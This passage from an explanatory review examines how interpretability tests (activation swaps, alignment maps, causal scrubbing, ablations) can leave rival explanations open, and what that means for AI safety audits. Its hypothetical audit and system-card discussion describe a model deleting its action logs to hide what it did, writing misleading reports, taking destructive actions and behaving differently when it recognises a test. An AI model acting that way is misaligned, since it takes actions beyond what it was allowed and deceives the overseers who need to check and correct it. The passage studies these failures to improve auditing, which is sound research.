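Only the last count bears directly on swaps, which could eliminate some of the 45,543 interpretations. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit from a second XOR network. In two of them, one neuron is on when the inputs are equal, and another is on unless both inputs are 1. The output neuron has to be on when the inputs differ, so it could turn on whenever the first neuron is off, or only when the first is off and the second is on.

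These two gates differ only when both neurons are off. No input produces this state, because the inputs would have to differ and both be 1. A swap can produce it if we run the network on (1, 1), where the second neuron is off, and take the first neuron's activation from (0, 1), where the first neuron is off. One interpretation then predicts an output of 1, and the other predicts 0.

The mappings that do pass the swaps aren't all real rivals either. For the second network, four of the 56 formulas they tried had perfect mappings, 12 in all. Two of the four are

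NOT(A AND B) AND (A OR B)

NOT((A AND B) OR NOT(A OR B))

The second formula is the first with its intermediate results negated. Swapping a result and swapping its negation always lead to the same prediction, so no swap could separate these formulas. They are better described as one algorithm written in two ways. The other two formulas form a similar pair. Both compute XOR and then add a redundant check that at least one input is 1.

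All 12 mappings place A AND B, or its negation, in the same neuron. They differ in how A OR B is split between two other neurons, and in whether the redundant check happens. More than one explanation therefore survives, but the explanations differ much less than the count of 12 suggests.

XOR is also an easy test to pass. It has four possible inputs, so each variable can be tested on only 16 pairs of base and donor inputs, and the output is always 0 or 1.

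### Wider networks, several tasks and handwritten digits

Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on many networks, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The table gives the median number of explanations per network.

| Search | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations of perfect circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Mappings with perfect IIA | 8 | 3,700 |

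Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced both counts. With three neurons per layer, the counts fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change up to six. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network learning more gates should use its neurons more efficiently. In a network with one easy task, two neurons can carry the same value, and each extra copy adds another valid mapping. The researchers didn't test this reason directly. We also can't tell from this experiment what to expect in a language model, which performs far more tasks but has far more neurons.

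They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. Its first part has two layers of 128 neurons, and its last part has three layers of three neurons and one output neuron. A search of the last part found 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be combined with any valid circuit for the first part, such as the whole first part, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

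This shows that multiple circuits aren't peculiar to logic gates. It is weaker evidence about scale, because the part that Méloux and colleagues searched was as small as the earlier networks. It also says nothing about swaps, since they counted circuits and didn't measure IIA. (Repeated searches of language models also find several circuits for one task, as with the 75 Pythia circuits.)

### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

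In the XOR mappings, each variable had its own neurons. Many studies of language models let the alignment map rotate the activations first, as in the Alpaca study, so that a variable can be spread over many neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens when the map can be any reversible function. A swap then takes three steps:

1. Apply the map to the base's and the donor's activations, which gives each a new set of coordinates.
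2. Replace the base's coordinates for the chosen variable with the donor's.
3. Apply the map in reverse and let the rest of the network run.

They prove that, for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some map of this kind gives a perfect match on swaps. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
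- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because the map can act as a lookup table. Every input has its own activation, so the activation identifies the input. A swap combines some coordinates from the base with others from the donor, and we can choose the coordinates so that no ordinary input has this combination. We are then free to assign the combination an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The output matches only because we built the prediction into the map. The fifth assumption covers the remaining case, where base and donor are the same input and the network gives its normal answer.

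The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained a reversible neural network as the map for the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names appear in the order "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". The map reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights. It also aligned the algorithm with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network can do the task.

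In the 410-million-parameter model, which starts to learn the task at about training step 3,000, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly along with the model's accuracy. The linear result looks much more like a measurement of the model, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument.

Flexible maps also failed in two cases. When the test prompts used names absent from training, the map's IIA on IOI was low. In a separate task, which checks whether two pairs of values are both equal or both unequal, one proposed algorithm stored the first value unchanged. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even though the information seems to be present in the network. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small.

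The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the choice of map to which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It notes that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some linear features need more than one dimension. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have clearly non-linear representations.

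That is a reasonable argument for starting with linear maps, but the lack of known exceptions is weaker evidence than it seems, because most researchers have searched with linear methods. Linear maps can also be too flexible. Sutter and colleagues found cases where a linear map's IIA was higher than the model's accuracy, so the map itself may have learned part of the task.

### A swap that opens an unused route

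A linear swap can also succeed through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that outputs its input x. It has three hidden neurons, with activations x, 0 and x, and

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant. It would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every input.

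Now swap along a direction that mixes the first two neurons equally. Such a swap replaces one weighted combination of activations and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. If v is the direction, with length 1, then

new activations = base activations + (donor's value along v − base's value along v) × v

Let x be 1 on the base and 5 on the donor. The base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the donor's are (5, 0, 5). The difference along v is 4 ÷ √2, and multiplying it by v adds 2 to each of the first two neurons. The new activations are (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the donor's value. The output changes because the first neuron differs between the inputs, and the swap along v uses that difference to move the second neuron away from 0. The swap produces the donor's output for every pair, so the hypothesis that this direction carries x has an IIA of 100%, although neither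 of the first two neurons normally affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the IOI circuit. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping along it has the desired effect. The direction was supposed to carry the position of the repeated name. They looked for it in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers, and in the residual stream just after that layer. In the table, an effect of 100% means the average preference for the right name has disappeared.

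| What the swap replaces | Effect on logit difference | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

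The MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected from the output. Removing the disconnected part of the learned MLP direction eliminated most of the direction's effect. Replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer, even though that swap transfers all the layer's information about the donor.

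Two further results suggest that the search created this effect. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. The residual-stream direction, which they consider genuine, closely matches the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions). No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later in the model, so they counted a direction there as "disconnected" if the three Name Movers can't read it.

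### Is the effect an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such an effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked on the Alpaca study, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that inputs naturally cause variation in disconnected directions, so even a good explanation can include some of that variation.

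Their main example is the toy network's third neuron, which everyone agrees carries x. With the output weights (0, 2, 1), the neuron's direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping only along the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The genuine direction would therefore also be an illusion by the test that counted against the MLP direction.

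This calculation depends on how long the connected part is. As Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote, Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. The footnote says that rescaling makes the objection stronger, but the arithmetic shows the opposite:

| Direction | Whole direction | Connected part, not rescaled | Connected part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
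| Mix of the first two neurons | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions pass the test with rescaling, but without it the genuine direction looks worse than the illusory one. Neither version identifies the illusory direction, because the toy network has only one connected direction and the connected part of every swap lies along it. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the toy network's hidden layer can make the two directions exchange roles. They argue that such a rotation would be artificial in a language model, because it would have to mix the activations of different components.

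Wu and colleagues' other objections concern the experiments:

- **The swaps rarely changed the answer.** They regard a 4.2% flip rate as a failure to find any structure, since GPT-2 does the task with over 90% accuracy. A change in the logit difference can also look large when little has happened. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves.
- **One experiment trained on a single pair.** Makelov and colleagues also found directions that changed a factual answer, such as the city where a landmark stands, but they trained each direction on one pair of facts. Such a direction may do no more than return the donor's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

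The second objection is convincing for the factual experiment, but it doesn't apply to IOI, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names, places and sentence templates. The first objection is less decisive, because several components in the IOI circuit contribute to the answer. Three components that each shifted the logit difference by nearly half would together reverse the answer.

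The two groups agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found an IIA of about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. The groups disagree about whether we can learn something about the network from an effect that appears only under intervention. The MLP direction at least partly does what the researchers trained it to do, which is relevant if the aim is to control the network. But the whole-layer swap is good evidence that the layer contributes little to how GPT-2 normally chooses a name.

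More recent work supports using the whole-layer swap as a reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that when an activation is split into parts at right angles, the effects of swapping each part approximately add up to the effect of swapping everything. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. If we apply this approximation to the MLP layer, swapping the rest must move the output back by about 55 percentage points, because 46.7 − 55 is roughly −8. This fits another description in Makelov and colleagues' paper, in which the layer contains two signals that normally cancel and swapping the part changes only one of them.

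Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that much of the excess comes from the training objective, which in DAS usually rewards a larger effect without limit. In a small Qwen model reading film reviews, swapping one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole state. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of swapping the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. So a larger effect alone is not better evidence that a direction carries the variable.

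However, an excess doesn't prove that a direction is illusory. The residual-stream direction in the IOI experiment also had a larger effect than the whole-state swap, 140.7% compared with 123.6%, and both groups accept that the position signal is there. The comparison also wouldn't reveal the illusion in the toy example, where swapping the illusory direction and swapping the whole layer both give an output of 5.

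### When causal scrubbing passes the wrong hypothesis

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed causal scrubbing in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The method makes only replacements that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component records only whether a number is greater than 3. If the number is 5, the experimenter can replace the component's activation with its activation on an input where the number is 8. The experimenter then checks whether the network's average loss, a measure of its errors, has stayed the same.

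Causal scrubbing can distinguish some algorithms that always give the same answer. The forum post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes a program that adds four numbers in a fixed order. The post tests hypotheses with all 24 possible orders, which all give the same total. Exchanging the first two numbers in the hypothesis did not change the scrubbed loss, but other changes to the order raised it.

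Causal scrubbing can't separate rival explanations if the hypothesis treats the whole computation as one step. In another example from *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a program answers a yes-or-no question about two numbers in several steps, and the hypothesis reaches the same answer in one. Both the correct description and the single-step hypothesis have a loss of 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels. The single-step hypothesis has no intermediate variable, so its only testable claim is about the final answer. A swap test would have the same limitation. A comment on the post points out that "this part runs quicksort" becomes testable once the hypothesis divides quicksort into steps that merge sort doesn't have.

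Averaging creates a separate problem, which can let through a hypothesis that predicts the wrong outputs. Suppose the task is to add a list of numbers whose last entry is always 1 or −1, and a faulty program always adds 2 too many. A false hypothesis says that the program ignores the last entry. Scrubbing therefore replaces this entry at random:

| Change to the last entry | Share of cases | Error after scrubbing |
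|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis passes. Comparing the program's output before and after each replacement would show that the hypothesis is false, because half of the replacements change the output by 2.

### Two inputs that always agree

A swap test that checks every output can still identify the wrong variable if two variables never differ in the tested inputs. For example, a network with inputs P and Q might be tested only on (0, 0) and (1, 1). In this network, a component C copies P, the output copies C, and Q has no effect.

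The false hypothesis that C copies Q correctly predicts that swapping C will change the output to 1 when (0, 0) is the base and (1, 1) is the donor. Its predictions for the other three pairs are also correct, so its IIA is 100%. Only an input such as (1, 0) can refute it. With (1, 0) as the donor and (0, 0) as the base, the hypothesis predicts an output of 0, but the network outputs 1.

The hypothesis is wrong about which input causes the output, even if P and Q are always equal. Some might still accept it in that case because it makes no false predictions, but researchers usually want an explanation that helps them predict what happens on new inputs. A more cautious version would include the condition "when P and Q are equal".

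The factual-recall experiment on GPT-2's first MLP layer may contain a real example, in which the prompt's relation and last word correspond to P and Q.

### How well do the remedies work?

**Simplicity** helps rule out explanations that contain unnecessary steps. In the second XOR network, it would favour the two formulas without the redundant check, but it wouldn't settle which neuron carries A OR B, because the rival mappings of those formulas are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an otherwise different account.

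Restricting the alignment map is essential because an unrestricted map can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. A linear map is a sensible default, but it misses variables that the network represents non-linearly and still allows the dormant-route effect. The same search on a network with random weights provides a useful baseline, as it did in the Alpaca study.

**Held-out donors** show whether a map has memorised its training examples. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map failed on new names. The MLP direction in GPT-2 still had its effect on new names and templates, so passing this test doesn't rule out a dormant route. New donors also need to differ from the old ones in a way that separates the rival hypotheses. If P equals Q in every new example too, the false hypothesis about C will pass again.

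A wider range of inputs can break that correlation, but researchers first have to suspect it. Even then, the test covers only the inputs they include, and the network could behave differently on others. In the XOR networks, new donors or inputs would not help, because the swaps already cover all four combinations. Separating the remaining mappings would require another kind of evidence, such as joint swaps that set two intermediate results from different donors. The published counts come from changing one variable at a time, so it is unknown how many mappings would survive joint swaps.

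## What can go wrong when an audit relies on weak tests?

An auditor has to decide whether a model is safe to deploy, whereas a researcher who can't separate two explanations of it can keep looking for a better experiment. The two explanations may predict different behaviour once people use the model. An ablation test can miss this difference, because both explanations may correctly predict that the ablation will remove an unwanted behaviour on the test prompts.

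### A hypothetical audit

Suppose a company wants to deploy a language model that runs commands on its servers. In testing, the model sometimes deletes a log file that records its actions, but only when its instructions conflict with a goal it received earlier and a log file is visible. An auditor writes 200 test prompts that meet both conditions and 200 ordinary prompts that meet neither.

The auditor searches the model's activations for a direction whose removal stops the deletions, and finds one. When the auditor ablates this direction, the model deletes no logs on the 200 test prompts. The auditor concludes that the direction carries the model's intention to hide its actions, and the company permanently removes the direction and deploys the model.

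At least three accounts predict this result:

- **Intention:** the direction carries a plan to hide what the model is doing, which forms when its instructions conflict.
- **Log detector:** the direction signals only that a log file is in view. The plan forms elsewhere.
- **Enabler:** the direction has the same value on every prompt, and the model needs it to delete any file at all.

They make different predictions for new prompts after deployment. The table treats the model's behaviour as all or nothing.

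| New prompt, with the direction removed | Intention | Log detector | Enabler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, no log file, and a report to write on its own actions | Accurate report | Misleading report | Misleading report |
| No conflict, and a request to delete a temporary file | Deletes it | Deletes it | Fails to delete it |

Only the auditor's account implies that the company has fixed the problem. Under the other two accounts, the model still plans to hide its actions but has lost one way to do it.

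Two swaps along the direction, in the original model, would separate the accounts:

| Base | Donor | Intention | Log detector | Enabler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log file, no conflict | Conflict, no log file | Deletes the log | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Log file and conflict | Conflict, no log file | Deletes the log | Leaves it | Deletes the log |

The first swap tests the auditor's conclusion. Without a swap, the model deletes nothing on either prompt, so a deletion after the swap would be hard to explain unless the direction carried information about the conflict. The second swap distinguishes between the two rival explanations.

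The auditor can't run either swap with the existing prompts, because each prompt has both features or neither. Swapping the direction from an ordinary prompt into a test prompt could rule out the enabler account, which predicts that the deletions will continue. But the intention and log-detector accounts make the same prediction for every swap between the two sets, so the auditor first has to write prompts with only one of the features.

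Even a deletion after the first swap wouldn't establish an intention. The direction might represent only the fact that the instructions conflict, and the model could also respond to that conflict by telling the user. Donors in which the model does tell the user would test this. Swapping from these donors should cause a deletion if the direction represents only the conflict, but not if it represents a plan to hide.

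Joshi and colleagues set a similar limit for research on refusals. If changing some activations changes how often a model refuses, researchers can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals).

This audit is invented. The studies and company reports below document some of the weaknesses that would make it possible to wrongly certify a model in this way, but none describes a real case.

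### Do researchers state their assumptions?

The auditor relied on at least two unstated assumptions: that no other part of the model carries the plan, and that counting deleted logs is a good measure of hiding. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) call these circuit completeness and metric sufficiency. For activation patching, they add pathway exclusivity, the assumption that the patch doesn't activate a route the network normally leaves unused.

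They examined how often published papers state such assumptions, using two samples:

| | 10 papers | 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
| What the coders used | Abstracts and searches of the main text | Titles, abstracts and publication details |
| Number of coders | One | Two |
| Papers with a dedicated section on identification assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Papers that offer a score in place of the assumptions | 5, and 3 more in part | 19 or 26, depending on how disagreements are settled |

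The last row counts papers that use a score, such as faithfulness or the size of an ablation's effect, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions this requires. Under the stricter rule, the count was two of the seven activation-patching papers in the larger sample, but all three on causal abstraction. Lin and Liu suggest that published work on illusions has made patching researchers more careful.

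The zero for the larger sample is weak evidence, because coders who read only abstracts couldn't have seen a section in the body of a paper. The zero for the smaller sample is more informative, but Lin and Liu chose those ten papers deliberately instead of at random. They accept that neither sample shows how common the problem is. Their two coders also agreed on only 57% of papers when judging whether an abstract disclosed assumptions, partly because they disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations should count.

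Six of the ten papers discussed their assumptions in part, so a missing section doesn't mean that a paper ignored the issue. The review found that none of the ten had a full test that could prove an assumption false. This standard is strict enough that the IOI paper doesn't meet it, even though its donor swaps could have contradicted its account of the S-Inhibition heads.

The review suggests that auditors who borrow a published method will often have to work out its assumptions themselves. It doesn't show that the papers' conclusions are wrong.

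### Does a model's explanation use the real cause of its answer?

An audit may also rely on what a model says about itself. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh asked whether a model that explains an answer draws on what caused it or makes up a plausible story afterwards. Eftekharizadeh planted a known cause by adding to each multiple-choice question a sentence that said an expert had chosen a particular wrong option.

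Over 2,116 questions, the planted cue raised the rate at which three models chose the named wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Their explanations rarely mentioned the expert (0.4% of the time in Llama-3.2-3B, 1.8% in Qwen3-1.7B and 6.4% in Qwen3-8B). But the computation that produces an explanation might use the cue even when the explanation doesn't mention it, so Eftekharizadeh looked at the activations.

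One test patched activations from the run that produced the answer (the donor) into the run that explained it. This moved the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale, and a donor whose cue named a different option moved them by 0.189. In a corrected comparison, the difference between the two donors was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. The patch had an effect, but the study found no sign that the effect depended on which cue the donor contained. Without the second donor, the first shift might have suggested that the patch had carried the cue across.

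The main test used a direction that encodes which option the expert named. In all three models, this direction accounted for at least 93% of the relevant variation in activations on new questions. At the last token before the answer, Eftekharizadeh either erased the activation's component along the direction or replaced it with its value under a cue naming another wrong option. An edit scores 1 if it changes the explanation's next-word probabilities as much as actually changing the cue would.

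Each edit had two controls. The first was a random direction with the same statistical spread as the model's activations. The second was a direction fitted by the same procedure after randomly relabelling the options, so that it no longer identified the cue. A model passed only if the edit's effect was clearly different from zero, the control reproduced less than half of that effect (allowing for sampling error), and the control's effect was close to zero.

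| Model | Erase | Replace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0000 | −0.0002 | No clear effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | Clear effect from replacing, but negligible |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0028 | 0.0000 | Relabelled direction reproduces 61% to 76% of the erasing effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | −0.0006 | 0.0005 | Passes on replacing, with a complication |

The result for Llama-3.2-3B is the closest to the hypothetical audit. The direction predicted the cue very well, and erasing that direction had a statistically clear effect, larger than that of erasing a random one. An auditor could easily have stopped there, but comparison with the relabelled direction, which changed the activations by a similar amount, showed that most of the effect didn't depend on the cue's identity.

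In Llama-3.2-1B, the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the relabelled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one. This complicates the result because a larger edit may have a larger effect whatever information it carries. Eftekharizadeh still reports the pass because the rule was fixed in advance, but doesn't treat it as clean evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

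The explanations may still depend on the cue. The edits changed one direction at one position in an early layer, but the sentence about the expert stayed in the prompt, where later tokens could attend to it directly. Changing the cue also changes both the option the expert names and whether the expert agrees with the model's answer, so even a successful test wouldn't have shown which one mattered. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the tests haven't established a causal role for the cue in the explanations. An auditor couldn't tell from these tests whether the explanations are trustworthy or invented.

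### When the code ablates something else

An auditor can also reach the wrong conclusion because the ablation didn't remove the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this failure in existing code that was supposed to zero one attention head.

Each head in GPT-2 small produces a block of numbers. The attention layer puts the blocks from its 12 heads side by side and multiplies them by a matrix, which mixes them before the result enters the residual stream. To ablate a head, the experimenter has to zero its block before this multiplication. The faulty code zeroed a block of the same size afterwards, when every number could contain contributions from all 12 heads.

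Huang compared the two versions on a task in which the model is given four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two versions' top five heads did not overlap. The effects were also almost uncorrelated in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model.

This was one faulty implementation, so we can't infer from it how many published results have the same error. But the error wasn't visible in the output, since the code ran normally and produced a plausible ranking. Huang's tests check that the intervention changes only the intended head's block, and that switching it off restores the original output exactly.

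In the corrected ablation, the top five heads mattered much more than random heads on new examples, but Huang couldn't show that they mattered specifically for copying. A comparison with arithmetic gave suggestive evidence of an advantage over random heads in the first run (p = 0.078) and weaker evidence in a larger one (p = 0.274).

The arithmetic task also shows how the choice of measurement can hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 0% of the arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, but one could still lower the probability it gave to the right answers. The same problem arises with rare unwanted behaviours. If a model deletes a log in one run out of 1,000, a few hundred runs will probably contain no deletions with or without an ablation. Measuring the probability that the model assigns to the deletion command would be more informative.

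### How far do safety claims rely on model internals?

In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used evidence from model internals in its published safety assessments. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests and their results, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It also reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware, while taking these actions, that they are transgressive.

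Two secondary accounts describe methods that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos. *White-Box Interpretability* describes a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers labelled features with terms such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and used gradients to estimate which ones influenced the model's behaviour. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a more direct intervention. Anthropic looked for activations that indicate the model has recognised a test without saying so, then suppressed them to see whether its behaviour changed.

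Each method leaves rival explanations open. A feature that is active during a destructive action shows that the model has some relevant information, but not that the information affects its decision. Gradient methods estimate influence, but they can miss components that back each other up, as one did with the OR gate. Suppression is a form of ablation. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress its apparent awareness of being tested, it may have been behaving well because it recognised the test, or the suppressed activations may carry a more general caution that also applies outside tests. Only the first explanation implies that the model will behave worse in deployment when it doesn't think anyone is testing it.

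Donor prompts that contain only a recognizable test or only a reason for caution could separate the two explanations. For example, an auditor could run an ordinary prompt that doesn't call for caution and take the replacement activations from an obvious test that doesn't call for it either. If the activations represent recognition of a test, the model should then act as though someone were testing it. If they represent caution, its behavior should change little.

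Most of the evidence in Anthropic's documents seems to be about behaviour. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far based on an automated behavioural audit. Incidents in cybersecurity evaluations led Anthropic to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as "low rather than very low" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

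Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour generally, and which the company hasn't noticed, is very unlikely. It gives four grounds:

- experience with earlier models
- experience with adversarially designed training processes
- the way Anthropic trained the models in question
- an alignment assessment

The Mythos 5 system card includes evidence from the model's internals as one part of its alignment assessment. A mistake about one direction would therefore weaken some of that evidence but not the whole argument.

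Internals matter more than this count suggests, because they can help where behavioural tests are weakest. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in use. The Mythos 5 card reports significant rates of such recognition, some of it not expressed in words, and the risk report lists as a limitation that it may be more common than Anthropic believes. If auditors use internals to decide whether to trust the behavioural tests, misreading the internals could affect their judgement of all those tests.

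METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that Anthropic described in a later announcement about independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

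Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions during Anthropic's review. Even so, readers of a report can check its reasoning but can't rerun an ablation with a better control.

The evidence comes from one company, so it doesn't show how developers in general use interpretability. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains more broadly that AI companies don't publish structured, standardised safety claims that others could clearly verify or refute. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. They also say it's unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

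### Is reliable prediction enough?

Supporters of pragmatic interpretability could reply that an audit doesn't need to find the one true mechanism. They judge a method by whether it succeeds on a measurable task, which it can do without a full explanation. As examples, Joshi and colleagues mention grandmasters who improved by learning concepts taken from a chess program, and directions inside a model that reliably make it refuse requests.

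The reply holds for some rival explanations. Two of the formulas for the XOR network differed only in whether they negated their intermediate results, and they gave the same prediction for every input and swap. An auditor would gain nothing by choosing between them. Joshi and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they ask whether the equivalence class left by the evidence is good enough for the task, even if it contains several explanations.

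But the three accounts in the hypothetical audit imply different behaviour in the deployed model, so an auditor who cares only about prediction still has to distinguish them. The 200 successful test prompts don't distinguish them. If the auditor drew those prompts at random from a larger set, finding no deletions would show with 95% confidence that the edited model deletes logs on fewer than about 1.5% of prompts in that set. That bound would not apply to prompts that ask for a report.

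Testing on a random sample of real prompts would help, but it might still miss the problem. Suppose 1% of real prompts involve both a conflict and a report to write, and the model misleads its user on 40% of those, or 0.4% of all prompts. A random sample of 200 would then have a 45% chance of containing no misleading report. An auditor who had considered the log-detector account would know to write such prompts deliberately. Thinking about mechanisms can therefore improve a purely behavioural audit by suggesting which prompts to test.

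Success on one measure also doesn't always carry over to another. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a classifier could identify a concept from a model's activations with high accuracy, but pushing the activations along the direction the classifier used didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. So the pragmatic reply works best when prompts after deployment resemble the audited ones and someone keeps checking that they do. It is much weaker for rare situations, or for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

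### What an audit should report

Lin and Liu propose a disclosure rule modelled on economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect state what must be true for their data to support it. Researchers would say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, and name the strategy that supports it. They would then list their assumptions in a numbered section, give a test or possible refutation for each, and explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu recognise that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from routine statements.

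An audit needs some further details, because its readers have to decide what to do with the model:

1. **Named rivals.** The auditor should write down at least the accounts on which the proposed fix would fail. Hu and colleagues recommend working out, for each account, where an intervention's effect should appear, which later quantities should change and which should stay roughly the same.
2. **A separating intervention.** At least one test should be one on which the rivals disagree, with the predictions and the pass mark fixed beforehand. Fresh data matter as well. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had an apparently clear effect of 0.0018 on the questions used to settle the design, but on the final test questions the effect was −0.0006 and indistinguishable from zero.
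3. **Recorded states.** The auditor should save the activations that each intervention produced, not only the outputs. Since these states determine an experiment's blind space, as Kadu and colleagues showed, someone who later thinks of a new rival can check whether the old experiment could have ruled it out. In the hypothetical audit, the recorded values would also reveal an enabler, because they would barely change between prompts.
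4. **Controls.** These should include a direction fitted to scrambled labels, a disturbance of the same size with no relevant content, and a check that the code changes only the intended component. The auditor should also report how large each edit actually was, because two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes.
5. **The whole equivalence class.** The report should list every account that survived and the inputs on which the survivors disagree.

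For the hypothetical audit, the last item would change the conclusion. Instead of "the direction carries the model's intention", the report would state that removing the direction stopped log deletions on 200 prompts that contained both a conflict and a log file. It would add that the direction could be a plan to hide, a log detector or an enabler, since all three fit the result. It would also state that the last two explanations predict misleading reports after deployment, and that nobody has yet tested the edited model on a prompt that asks for a report.
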